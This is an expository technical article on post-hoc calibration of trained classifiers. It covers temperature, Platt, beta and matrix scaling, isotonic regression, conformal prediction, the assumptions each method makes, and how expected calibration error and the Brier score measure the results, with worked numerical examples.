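# Calibration and density methods added to trained models, and whether their assumptions fit the model

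## What is added to a finished model, and what it takes for granted

Post-hoc uncertainty methods add probabilities, ranges or warning signals to the predictions of a trained machine-learning model, called the base model, without changing the model itself. People use them mostly because many models report confidence figures that don't match how often they are right. Retraining a large model to fix this is expensive, and impossible for someone who can only send it inputs and collect its outputs. A post-hoc method may need only a few hundred labelled examples and a few lines of code. But it also relies on assumptions about the model, the data or how the model is run, and the people who trained the model were usually not trying to satisfy them.

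### The base model and its data

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most neural network classifiers do this in three steps. First, a stack of layers turns the input, such as an image, into a long vector of numbers z, called the features. A final linear layer then computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets. This gives one raw score per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. With three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

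A model is frozen once its weights stop changing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into features) and trained only a linear layer with a softmax on top to classify satellite and aerial images. A post-hoc method added afterwards treats the encoder and linear layer together as the base model.

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a delivery time of 20 minutes, instead of a class. Some regression models output a whole density, as *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes. A density is a function over the possible answers, and the area under it across any interval is the probability that the answer falls there. Its height is not a probability and can exceed 1. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, peaks at about 4. Densities can also describe features instead of answers.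 A high value then means that inputs like this one were common in the data used to fit the density.

The labelled data are split into three parts. The training set determines the base model's weights, the calibration set is used to fit the post-hoc method, and the test set is used to measure the result. The calibration set must be separate from the training set because a large network may have nearly memorised its training cases, and its errors on them would then be much smaller than its errors on new cases. Calibration sets tend to be small. Lehmann and colleagues had 24,800 training images, 400 calibration images and 6,300 test images for one of their collections, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest around 500 calibration cases as a moderate number.

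### Calibration and coverage

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. In the full form that Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, use, a classifier f satisfies

P(Y = k | f(X) = p) = p_k for every class k,

where X is the input, Y the true class and p the whole vector of probabilities. Gather all the inputs for which the classifier outputs (0.67, 0.24, 0.09): 67% of them must belong to class 1, 24% to class 2 and 9% to class 3. Top-class calibration is much weaker. It gathers all the inputs whose largest probability is 0.67, whichever class that is, and requires only that the top guess be right in 67% of them.

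The difference can matter a good deal. Suppose that among the inputs with this vector, class 1 occurs 67% of the time, class 2 occurs 9% of the time and class 3 occurs 24% of the time. Top-class calibration is perfect for these inputs, but if class 3 is the dangerous diagnosis, the doctor sees a probability of 9% when the true one is 24%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives this as the reason to care about full calibration in safety-critical work, where the right action may depend on an unlikely but harmful outcome. A third definition, class-wise calibration, checks the probability of each class separately. As *Classifier Calibration* (2021) illustrates, it groups all inputs with 0.4 for class 1, while top-class calibration considers only the inputs for which 0.4 is the highest probability.

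Researchers mostly settle for calibrating the top class because full calibration is so hard to check. A vector of a thousand probabilities almost never recurs, so they can't group cases with the same prediction and count the outcomes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) calls full calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a fully calibrated predictor from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes.

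A well-calibrated model can also be a poor classifier. If 30% of all cases are positive, a model that outputs 0.3 for every input is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell positive cases from negative ones. Berta and colleagues therefore argue against judging a correction by its calibration error alone. They add that no function of the probabilities can lower a classifier's refinement error, the part of its loss that comes from failing to tell the classes apart. A post-hoc correction can make the probabilities accurately reflect a model's confusion between two classes, but it cannot reduce that confusion.

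Coverage is the corresponding notion for methods that return a set of classes or an interval of numbers. It is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. With an error rate α chosen by the user, the usual target is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set for input X; α = 0.1 asks for 90%. The probability here is an average over all inputs. A method that covers 98% of the easy four-fifths of the inputs and 58% of the hard fifth has 90% coverage. So, more than comfortably, does a method that always returns every class.

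### What the methods take from the model

The simplest methods use a function called a calibration map to turn the base model's probabilities into better ones. Temperature scaling, the best-known example, divides all the logits by one number fitted on the calibration set. If that number is 2, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities become roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Class 1 is still the most likely, but its probability has fallen from about 0.67 to 0.51.

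Conformal prediction scores how badly each candidate answer fits the model's output, then returns every answer whose score is at or below a cut-off computed from a calibration set. A common score is one minus the probability, which gives the three classes scores of 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91. With a cut-off of 0.80, the method returns classes 1 and 2. A worse base model would have led to a higher cut-off, and at 0.95 the method would return all three classes, which is correct but uninformative.

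Other methods use prediction errors, the gaps between a regression model's outputs and the true values. They don't apply to the three-class example, because class labels have no distances between them. For the delivery estimate of 20 minutes, if 90% of the calibration errors were under 3 minutes, such a method would return an interval of about 17 to 23 minutes. Another option is to fit a distribution around the prediction and measure its spread. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) does this for frozen networks without access to their internals.

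None of this distinguishes an ambiguous input from one unlike anything in the training data. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on this point. It credits temperature scaling with needing little enough computation for very large models, but not with capturing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the world. Methods that use the network's internals try to capture it.

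Some methods fit a density to the features of the training data and return a single number for how typical a new input is. That number can differ widely between two images that both have logits (2, 1, 0), since a network may reduce a thousand features to three logits, and many different feature vectors then give the same logits. Bergna and colleagues also use activations inside the network, but they leave the logits unchanged and attach a variance that grows as the activations move away from those that the training data produced.

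Methods that use the weights replace the single trained set of weights with a distribution over similar sets that fit the training data about as well. Suppose there are only two such sets, equally plausible, which give logits (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) for the same input. The probability of class 1 is 0.84 under the first and 0.42 under the second. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, which is close to the original answer, but the gap between 0.84 and 0.42 also shows that the training data did not determine this prediction.

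### Three questions for any of them

A method can make the needed correction only if its limited family of functions includes it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists the usual families for two classes: maps that are constant within bins, maps that never decrease, and logistic curves with two parameters. Berta and colleagues give an example of an error that a rigid family could not correct. A model is overconfident when it outputs 0.6, where the true frequency is 0.5, and underconfident when it outputs 0.9, where the true frequency is 0.99. With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by the temperature. Turning 0.6 into 0.5 would take an infinitely high temperature, and turning 0.9 into 0.99 takes one of about 0.48, so no single temperature can do both. A nondecreasing map could, but more flexible families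 need more calibration data, and 400 cases is not many.

Density methods also make assumptions that may not hold. Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners often train a regression model to output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, even though they usually know the true distribution isn't Gaussian. Because that assumption is wrong, even infinite data would not make the standard deviation reliable.

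Fitting a method to a trained model takes for granted that people will later use the model on the same kind of data, and run it the same way, as when they fitted the method. Lehmann and colleagues tested a change in the data by fitting a temperature on clean images and then adding synthetic cloud to the test images. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins by confidence. For the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, ECE averaged 0.034 on clean images without any correction. At the third of five levels of cloud, it was 0.400 without the temperature and 0.403 with it. The exact figures may not carry over to real weather, but the problem is general, because a temperature fitted on clean images contains no information about clouded ones. Correction can even make calibration worse, as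 Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found for some vision models under severe shifts in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025).

Calibration can become inaccurate even when the data stay the same. If an operator serves the model at lower numerical precision or resizes the images with a different routine, the same picture can produce different logits from those used for calibration.

A method may rely on a quantity that training did not determine. If we add 10 to each logit in the example, changing (2, 1, 0) to (12, 11, 10), the softmax still returns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The standard training loss for classifiers, the log loss, depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is also the same for both sets of logits. This is harmless for temperature scaling, which also uses only differences. But someone who used the largest logit as a sign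 of how familiar an input is could get 2 from one network and 12 from another with identical predictions. A penalty on large weights may happen to determine the overall level of the logits, though nobody chose the penalty for that purpose.

Training gives more support to assumptions about a model's probabilities than to assumptions about its features. The log loss is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities, so training at least aims at the probabilities that a calibration map tries to recover. The log loss provides no similar target for the shape of the feature distribution or for where the features of an unfamiliar input will fall.

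### Losing a guarantee and losing usefulness

Wrong assumptions can do different kinds of damage. A theorem guarantees that conformal prediction reaches its target coverage with any base model and any score, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Without exchangeability, the guarantee no longer applies, whereas a poor score only makes the sets less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. Coverage still holds, but the sets are random samples of the classes, just large enough to reach the target. With three classes and a 90% target, the sets contain 2.7 classes on average.

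The loss of usefulness is generally easier to notice than the failure of exchangeability, because the sets are visibly huge. When exchangeability fails, the sets may look as neat as before while missing the true answer more and more often, and only fresh labels would reveal this. Coverage doesn't have to fall in that case, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

An assumption that one method needs for its coverage guarantee may affect only the interval widths in another. An interval of 1.64 standard deviations on each side of a Gaussian prediction contains the truth 90% of the time if the errors really are Gaussian with that spread. Otherwise, the 90% isn't guaranteed. Angelopoulos and Bates keep the questionable standard deviation but multiply it by a factor from the conformal procedure instead of 1.64. Coverage then no longer depends on the Gaussian assumption, and a bad standard deviation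 only makes intervals too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

Temperatures, feature densities and distributions over weights have no comparable theorem that holds for every model and dataset. Their estimates are only as good as their assumptions, and checking them requires labels from the setting where the model is used. Lehmann and colleagues could measure an ECE of 0.40 on their clouded images because they had labels. A user in the field would have had only the model's confidence to go by, which was little help in their tests. Under the heaviest cloud, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions left accuracy on the rest almost unchanged.

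## Rescaling a classifier's probabilities

A calibration map is a formula with adjustable parameters, and most maps are fitted in much the same way. The base model runs once over the calibration set, and an optimiser then searches for the parameters that minimise the corrected probabilities' log loss on that set. Histogram binning and isotonic regression minimise squared error instead. The formulas have from one parameter to more than a million, and the choice of formula determines which errors the map can correct.

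Let z = (z₁, …, z_K) now stand for the logits of a model with K classes. With two classes, a single logit z is enough. It is the log-odds of the positive class, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it back into the probability p.

### One temperature for every logit

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits z by T and outputs softmax(z/T), where T > 0 is the only fitted number. With K classes, a T above 1 draws all the probabilities towards 1/K, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. Dividing by a positive number cannot reorder the logits, so the predicted class stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes a prediction. They also show that it gives the same probabilities when applied to the log-probabilities, which differ from the logits only by a constant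 common to all classes. Someone who has only a model's probabilities can therefore still use the method.

Finding T is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T. At the best T, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the loss one would expect if the rescaled probabilities were true. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is exactly one such T as long as the base model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every prediction toward total certainty. This can easily happen with a small calibration set, since a classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of classifying 100 cases correctly. One remedy is to forbid values of T below 1. Another is Laplace smoothing, which keeps the probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

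Temperature scaling gives exactly correct probabilities only if the true log-odds between any two classes i and j equal (z_i − z_j)/T, with the same T for every pair of classes and every input. If a model is very overconfident about one group of inputs and only slightly overconfident about another, the fitted T is a compromise between the values that suit each group.

McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, show this compromise in classifiers for skin lesions. They fitted one temperature on all the calibration images and another only on images with a malignancy probability below 0.5. A doctor who fears a missed cancer more than a false alarm would set the decision threshold in that range. For their EfficientNet B7 network, the restricted temperature lowered the ECE for probabilities below 0.5 from 0.0080 to 0.0058, but raised it for those above 0.5 from 0.0135 to 0.0287.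 Without any correction, the two figures were 0.0264 and 0.0525. For a ResNet101 on the same images, the choice of temperature made little difference, so how much the assumption matters depends on the model.

### An offset, or two different slopes

Platt scaling, for two classes, adds an offset to the slope:

q = σ(az + b).

John Platt designed Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are distances from a decision boundary rather than probabilities. The offset b corrects a general tendency to favour one class. Temperature scaling can't do this, because a logit of 0 divided by any T is still 0, so a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Platt scaling's two parameters can also correct the model that was overconfident at 0.6 and underconfident at 0.9. With a = 2.56 and b = −1.04, 0.6 becomes 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.99, which are the true probabilities. The same parameters also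 change 0.5 to 0.26, which may or may not be right.

Some people apply the logistic curve to the probability p instead of its logit. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that this version cannot leave every probability unchanged, so it makes an already calibrated model worse. For example, the curve σ(4p − 2) matches the identity in value and slope at p = 0.5, but it turns 0.9 into 0.83 and 1 into 0.88. Two papers that report results for "Platt scaling" may therefore have tested different maps.

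Beta calibration has three fitted numbers:

q = σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c), with a and b not negative.

The formula comes from assuming that the model's probabilities follow one Beta distribution among the positive cases and another among the negative ones. A Beta density is proportional to a power of p times a power of 1 − p, so the log ratio of two such densities is a weighted sum of log p and log(1 − p) plus a constant. *Classifier Calibration* explains that one can therefore fit the map as an ordinary logistic regression with log p and log(1 − p) as inputs.

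Beta calibration's extra parameter gives it something like a separate temperature for each end of the probability scale. When p is close to 0, log(1 − p) is nearly zero and log p is nearly the logit, so the map multiplies the logit by roughly a. When p is close to 1, it multiplies the logit by roughly b. The parameter c adds an offset. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the logit, and setting c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. But the map can never decrease, and it has at most one gradual change of slope. For a badly miscalibrated model that needs a more complicated curve, *Classifier Calibration* suggests a non-parametric method.

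### A factor for each class, or a whole matrix

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, extended Platt scaling to many classes in two ways. Vector scaling gives every class its own factor and offset:

q = softmax(v₁z₁ + b₁, …, v_K z_K + b_K).

Vector scaling has 2K fitted numbers and can correct a model that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others, or that predicts some classes too often. Matrix scaling outputs softmax(Wz + b), where W is a full K × K matrix, so it has K² + K fitted numbers. The entry in row i and column j of W adds a multiple of class j's logit to class i's. If a model often mistakes wolves for huskies, matrix scaling can raise the wolf logit whenever the husky logit is high. Both methods can change the predicted class, which can raise or lower accuracy.

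*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduces Dirichlet calibration, which applies a matrix to the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits, so it also works for classifiers that have no logits. It generalises beta calibration by replacing Beta distributions with Dirichlet ones.

The choice between logits and log-probabilities doesn't affect temperature scaling, but it does affect vector and matrix scaling. For example, vector scaling with factors (1, 2, 1) and no offsets turns the equivalent logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) into (2, 2, 0) and (12, 22, 10). The first result makes classes 1 and 2 equally likely, while the second makes class 2 practically certain. Vector and matrix scaling of raw logits therefore depend on the logits' arbitrary overall level. Using log-probabilities removes this problem because they are the same in both cases.

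### Bins and steps

Histogram binning fits a step function instead of a smooth curve. It divides the range of probabilities into M bins and replaces each probability with the share of positive calibration cases in its bin, so it has M fitted numbers if the bin edges are fixed in advance. It can follow a curve of any shape, including one that falls, at the resolution of its bins, but its estimates are noisy. With 400 calibration cases in 15 equally full bins, each bin has about 27 cases, and the estimate of a true frequency of 0.5 has a standard error of nearly 0.1. Binning also removes all differences in probability between cases in the same bin.

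Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It looks for the function f that minimises

Σ (f(p_i) − y_i)²

over the calibration cases, where y_i is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and f may never decrease. To find it, sort the cases by predicted probability and start with each label as its own step. Whenever a step is higher than the next one, merge the two and give the merged step their average. The labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The number of steps depends on the data, and can be large.

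Isotonic regression assumes that cases with higher predicted probabilities are positive at least as often as cases with lower ones. If that holds, it can correct any distortion. It is also prone to overfitting on small datasets, as *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) warns. In the small example, for instance, the top step is exactly 1 based on only two cases, and if a later case on that step is negative, the log loss is infinite. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran into this in their tests for *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, where isotonic regression did very badly on log loss but reasonably well on the Brier score, which has no infinite penalty.

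Both methods handle only two classes. For K classes, people usually fit K separate maps, one for each class against the rest, and then rescale the K results to sum to 1. This can change which class is most likely. Guo and colleagues found that this tended to hurt accuracy, though *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) reports that the predicted class very rarely changed in its experiments.

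### The right correction for Gaussian logits

Temperature, Platt, vector and matrix scaling all apply a linear function to the logits, with or without an offset. Berta and colleagues find that a linear function often isn't enough, even in a very simple case. Suppose there are two classes, with shares π₊ and π₋, the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and the base model is a logistic regression. Its logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is also Gaussian in each class, with means m₊ and m₋ and variances s₊² and s₋².

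By Bayes' theorem, the true log-odds of the positive class at a logit z are the logarithm of π₊/π₋ plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at z:

log(π₊/π₋) + log(s₋/s₊) − (z − m₊)²/(2s₊²) + (z − m₋)²/(2s₋²).

Multiplying out the squares gives az² + bz + c, with

a = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²),

b = m₊/s₊² − m₋/s₋²,

c = log(π₊s₋/(π₋s₊)) + m₋²/(2s₋²) − m₊²/(2s₊²).

The correct calibration map is therefore σ(az² + bz + c), which is quadratic in the logit. The squared term disappears only if the two variances are equal, in which case Platt scaling on the logit is correct. Temperature scaling is correct only if c = 0 as well. When the variances are equal and the classes are equally common, this requires the two means to be equal in size and opposite in sign, such as 2 and −2. Berta and colleagues see no reason to expect this in practice.

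In this example, the two classes are equally common. The logits have mean 2 and variance 1 for the positive class, and mean −2 and variance 4 for the negative class. The formulas give true log-odds of −0.375z² + 2.5z − 0.807 at logit z. The table compares the true frequencies with the probabilities from the base model and from two corrections, each the best of its kind given unlimited calibration data.

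| Logit z | Base model | Best temperature (T ≈ 0.66) | Best nondecreasing map | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

No temperature can change the 0.50 in the first row. In the other rows, a logit of 2 needs a T of 0.74, a logit of 4 needs 1.25 and a logit of 6 needs 8.7, so no single temperature corrects them all. The best single T is below 1 because the model is underconfident on most negative cases, but that value makes the overconfident predictions at logits of 4 and 6 worse.

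A nondecreasing map does much better. It is exactly right up to a logit of about 2.8. The true frequency peaks at 3.3 and then falls, but the map cannot fall, so it assigns 0.96 to every logit above 2.8. The true frequency falls because the negative class is more spread out. At a logit of 6, which is four standard deviations above the mean of either class, the negative class still has half the density of the positive class. Above 6.3, negative cases are more common.

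Only about one case in 32,000 has a logit of 6 or more. A calibration set of 400 has about a 1% chance of containing even one, and the error at z = 6 adds almost nothing to the average loss. Temperature scaling's error near z = 0 matters far more, since about a fifth of all cases have logits between −1 and 1, and a simple offset would remove much of it. A fitted quadratic extrapolates from common logits to rare ones. If the real tails aren't Gaussian, it may reduce confidence that was justified, and a few hundred labels would be too few to detect the error.

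People often explain the logistic map by assuming Gaussian scores, as *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (2018) does. Berta and colleagues remark that using the map doesn't require that assumption. The log density ratio only has to be affine in the score, and many pairs of distributions satisfy this. Suppose the scores follow exponential distributions with mean 3 for the positive class and mean 1 for the negative. With equally common classes, the true log-odds are 0.67z − 1.10, which Platt scaling fits exactly, even though the distributions are skewed and their variances are 9 and 1. So unequal variances are a reason to reject an affine map only if the scores are Gaussian.

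For two classes, a quadratic map has three fitted parameters. Berta and colleagues found that it gave better log loss than the affine and linear maps on tabular data, mainly when there were many calibration cases. For K classes, the same derivation applied to vectors gives a correction that is quadratic in the logits, which reduces to matrix scaling if all the classes have the same covariance matrix.

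### When classes overlap

Temperature scaling can also fail because a network fits its training data closely. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that this can happen even if an oracle that knows the true probabilities chooses T.

In the simplest case, each input is a point on a line and the K classes come in pairs. The inputs of one class in a pair fill an interval of length 1, and those of the other fill the same interval shifted by α, so the two intervals overlap over a length of 1 − α. At any point in the overlap, each of the two classes has a true probability of 1/2 and all other classes have 0.

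The proof relies on two assumptions about the base model. The first is that, at every training point, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than log K, and the others lie within a constant of one another. The second is that the labelled class's logit changes little in a small neighbourhood of enough of those points. Large gaps between logits are realistic. In a ResNeXt-50 network that Chidambaram and Ge trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the largest logit averaged 14.6 on the training images and the second largest averaged 0.4.

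If a training point in the shared stretch has label A and its partner class is B, then with probability at least 1/2 no training point of class B lies within K/(4N) of it, where N is the total number of training points. The model stays confident in A around such a point, and these neighbourhoods together cover a fixed fraction of the shared stretch. Inside them, B is the true class half of the time, so how well temperature scaling works there depends on how much probability it can give to B.

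If T is below 1, the gap of log K widens, and B gets less than 1/K. If T is above 1, some probability moves away from class A, but it spreads over B and all the other classes, because their logits are about as high as B's. B's probability is therefore still of the order of 1/K. The log loss on those cases is about log K, when it should be log 2. Averaged over all inputs, the error is at least of the order of (1 − α − 1/K) log K, which grows with the number of classes as fast as the error of a uniform guess.

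Suppose there are 100 classes, with a logit of 10 for A and 0 for all the others. The best temperature in the shared stretch is about 2.2, which gives A its correct probability of 0.5. The other 99 classes split the remaining 0.5 evenly, so B gets 0.005 instead of 0.5. The average log loss is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities and 4.61 for a uniform guess. Chidambaram and Ge's phrase "no better than random" is therefore true of the loss's rate of growth, but not of its exact value. Temperature scaling gives classes with equal logits equal probabilities, so it cannot favor B, the only real candidate besides A. Matrix scaling could help in this toy case, with an entry that raises B's logit whenever A's is high.

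Chidambaram and Ge change the training instead. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two inputs, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. Most points where A and B overlap are averages of an input from A and an input from B, so the training target there gives both classes a substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error then stays below a constant, regardless of the overlap or the number of classes, provided the model isn't wildly overconfident in the small regions that no mixture reaches. The proof requires mixtures of d + 1 points for inputs with d dimensions, and wide gaps between classes that don't overlap. Mixing that many points is impractical when d is large, and the claim that ordinary two-point Mixup is enough for neural networks is a conjecture.

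Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are weaker support for the theory than they seem, because the search for the temperature T almost certainly stopped too early. On two Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions, the log loss of a normally trained network with temperature scaling rose from 0.26 to 4.30 as the overlap increased, while with Mixup alone it rose from 0.19 to 0.82. But with two classes, a huge temperature makes every probability 0.5 and gives a log loss of 0.69 on any data, so a properly fitted temperature should never give a loss near 4.30. At the greatest overlap, a huge temperature would even have been nearly correct, because the best possible classifier is right only about 53% of the time. The CIFAR-100 result has the same flaw, since the loss with clean labels was 5.50 and a uniform guess over 100 classes gives 4.61. Chidambaram and Ge followed the original implementation by Guo and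 colleagues, in which Berta and colleagues later found a convergence problem that has since been repaired. The flaw doesn't affect the theorem, which is about large numbers of classes, but it means the experiments provide little evidence of how often real networks are in the situation the theorem describes.

### Keeping a full matrix from overfitting

Matrix scaling is a natural choice when a classifier confuses particular classes, but it needs a lot of data. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues had to fit 10,100 parameters with 5,000 images, and calibration got much worse. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the fit did not converge. When they fitted vector scaling, the factors came out nearly equal, so the result was close to temperature scaling. They concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional".

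The failure of an overfitted matrix is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a more complicated correction may exist that 5,000 images cannot pin down without help. Berta and colleagues supply the help in the form of penalties. Their method, structured matrix scaling, starts with an ordinary temperature, fitted with Laplace smoothing. It then takes the rescaled probabilities p and outputs

softmax((I + diag(v) + M) log p + b).

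I is the identity matrix, v holds one adjustment for each class, M holds the interactions between classes and has zeros on its diagonal, and b holds the offsets. Setting v, M and b to zero gives temperature scaling. Allowing v and b to be nonzero gives vector scaling, and allowing M to be nonzero as well gives matrix scaling.

The fit minimises the log loss on n calibration cases plus

(K/n)‖b‖² + (K/n)‖v‖² + (K(K − 1)/n)‖M‖²,

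where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Every departure from temperature scaling thus has a cost, and it has to earn that cost back by lowering the log loss. With 10 classes and 400 cases, the weights are 0.025 for b and v and 0.225 for M. Ten times as many cases make all of them ten times smaller. More classes make the weight on M grow fastest, because M has the most entries with which to fit noise.

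Kull and colleagues had already penalized the offsets and off-diagonal entries in Dirichlet calibration. Their penalties became weaker as the number of off-diagonal entries grew, but Berta and colleagues found in a search over settings that penalties generally work better when they become stronger. The initial temperature also matters because it puts the logits on a common scale. A given change in the matrix has a larger effect on large logits, so without that scale the same penalty would constrain some models more than others. Tuned weights did better than the formula's simple ones on the 33 datasets used for the search but had no advantage on 32 others, so Berta and colleagues kept the simple ones.

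On CIFAR-100, unpenalised matrix scaling raised the log loss of a 110-layer ResNet by 35.4. Dirichlet calibration, with a fixed default penalty instead of the search that Kull and colleagues recommend, raised it by 0.40. Structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608, but a single temperature lowered it by 0.602, which somewhat supports Guo and colleagues for this network. For LeNet-5, a much older and smaller design, the temperature lowered the loss by 0.134 and structured matrix scaling by 0.273. Whether a single temperature is enough seems to depend on the network, and with the penalties there is little risk in trying matrix scaling.

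For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a matrix would have a million entries, and Berta and colleagues fitted only v and b. The map is also still linear in the log-probabilities, so it cannot reproduce the rise and fall in the Gaussian example. A full quadratic map could, but it has K³ + K² + K fitted numbers, which is 1,110 for ten classes and over a million for a hundred. Berta and colleagues did not try it beyond two classes.

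## Measuring whether recalibration helped

Recalibration can lower a model's calibration error and still make its probabilities less useful. Whether it helped therefore depends on the measure, and the most common one, expected calibration error (ECE), is a poor way to judge this.

### How ECE works and where it goes wrong

To compute a classifier's ECE, take its highest probability, called its confidence, on each of n labelled test cases. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 15 of equal width, and sort the cases into them. For each bin B_m, compute the average confidence, conf(B_m), and the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m). The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

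ECE = Σ (|B_m|/n) |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose 60 of 100 cases fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are correct. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.65, and 28 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The ECE is an average, so it can be low even when one bin is badly calibrated. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) give an example with ten equally full bins and an ECE of about 0.02, in which one bin is off by 0.071. They suggest plotting the share of cases whose calibration gap is at most ε, for every ε, which makes such a bin easy to see.

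Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If half the cases in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85. The measured gap is zero, even though every prediction in the bin is off by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error. They also show that for any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one model, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

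They looked for hidden error in a VGG16 image classifier by applying Platt scaling with 20,000 ImageNet images and measuring the result on 25,000 others. With 15 bins, the calibration error was around 0.02. With finer bins, it was at least twice as high. (They used the root of the mean squared gap instead of the mean absolute gap, but found the same pattern for the ECE.)

More bins also raise the measured ECE by adding noise, because each bin's observed frequency then comes from fewer cases, as in histogram binning. With 400 test cases in 15 equally full bins and true frequencies near 0.5, even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of about 0.08. With 10,000 cases it would get about 0.015. Small test sets therefore make well-calibrated models look worse than they are.

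Subtracting a correction from the squared error removes most of this bias. If the model outputs the same value for all n_m cases in a bin and the observed frequency is y, the correction subtracts y(1 − y)/(n_m − 1) from the squared gap. Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from meteorology and proved that the number of test cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the usual estimator needs a number proportional to the number of bins. The correction does not account for errors that cancel within a bin.

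All this favors calibration maps that use bins themselves. Both histogram binning and the ECE work with average outcomes in groups of cases. A map with ten possible outputs fills at most ten of the ECE's 15 bins, which limits the effect of noise. Merging a strong prediction with a weak one does not increase the ECE as long as the merged value is right on average.

### What a map can and cannot improve

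The Brier score does register the loss when a map merges predictions that should be different. With two classes, it is the average of (p − Y)², where p is the predicted probability of the positive class and Y is 1 or 0. Let c be the true frequency of positives among all cases that receive the same p. Within that group Y varies around c with variance c(1 − c), so

E[(p − Y)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)].

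The first term is the calibration error, which is squared here but not in the ECE, and the second is the refinement error. The refinement error is small when the model sorts cases into groups where one outcome is nearly certain.

An example model outputs 0.9 for half the cases, where the true rate is 0.7, and 0.1 for the other half, where it is 0.3. The table compares the model's outputs with those of the correct recalibration map and with a constant prediction. The ECE here uses the probability of the positive class.

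| Predictions | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (base model) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (correct map) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

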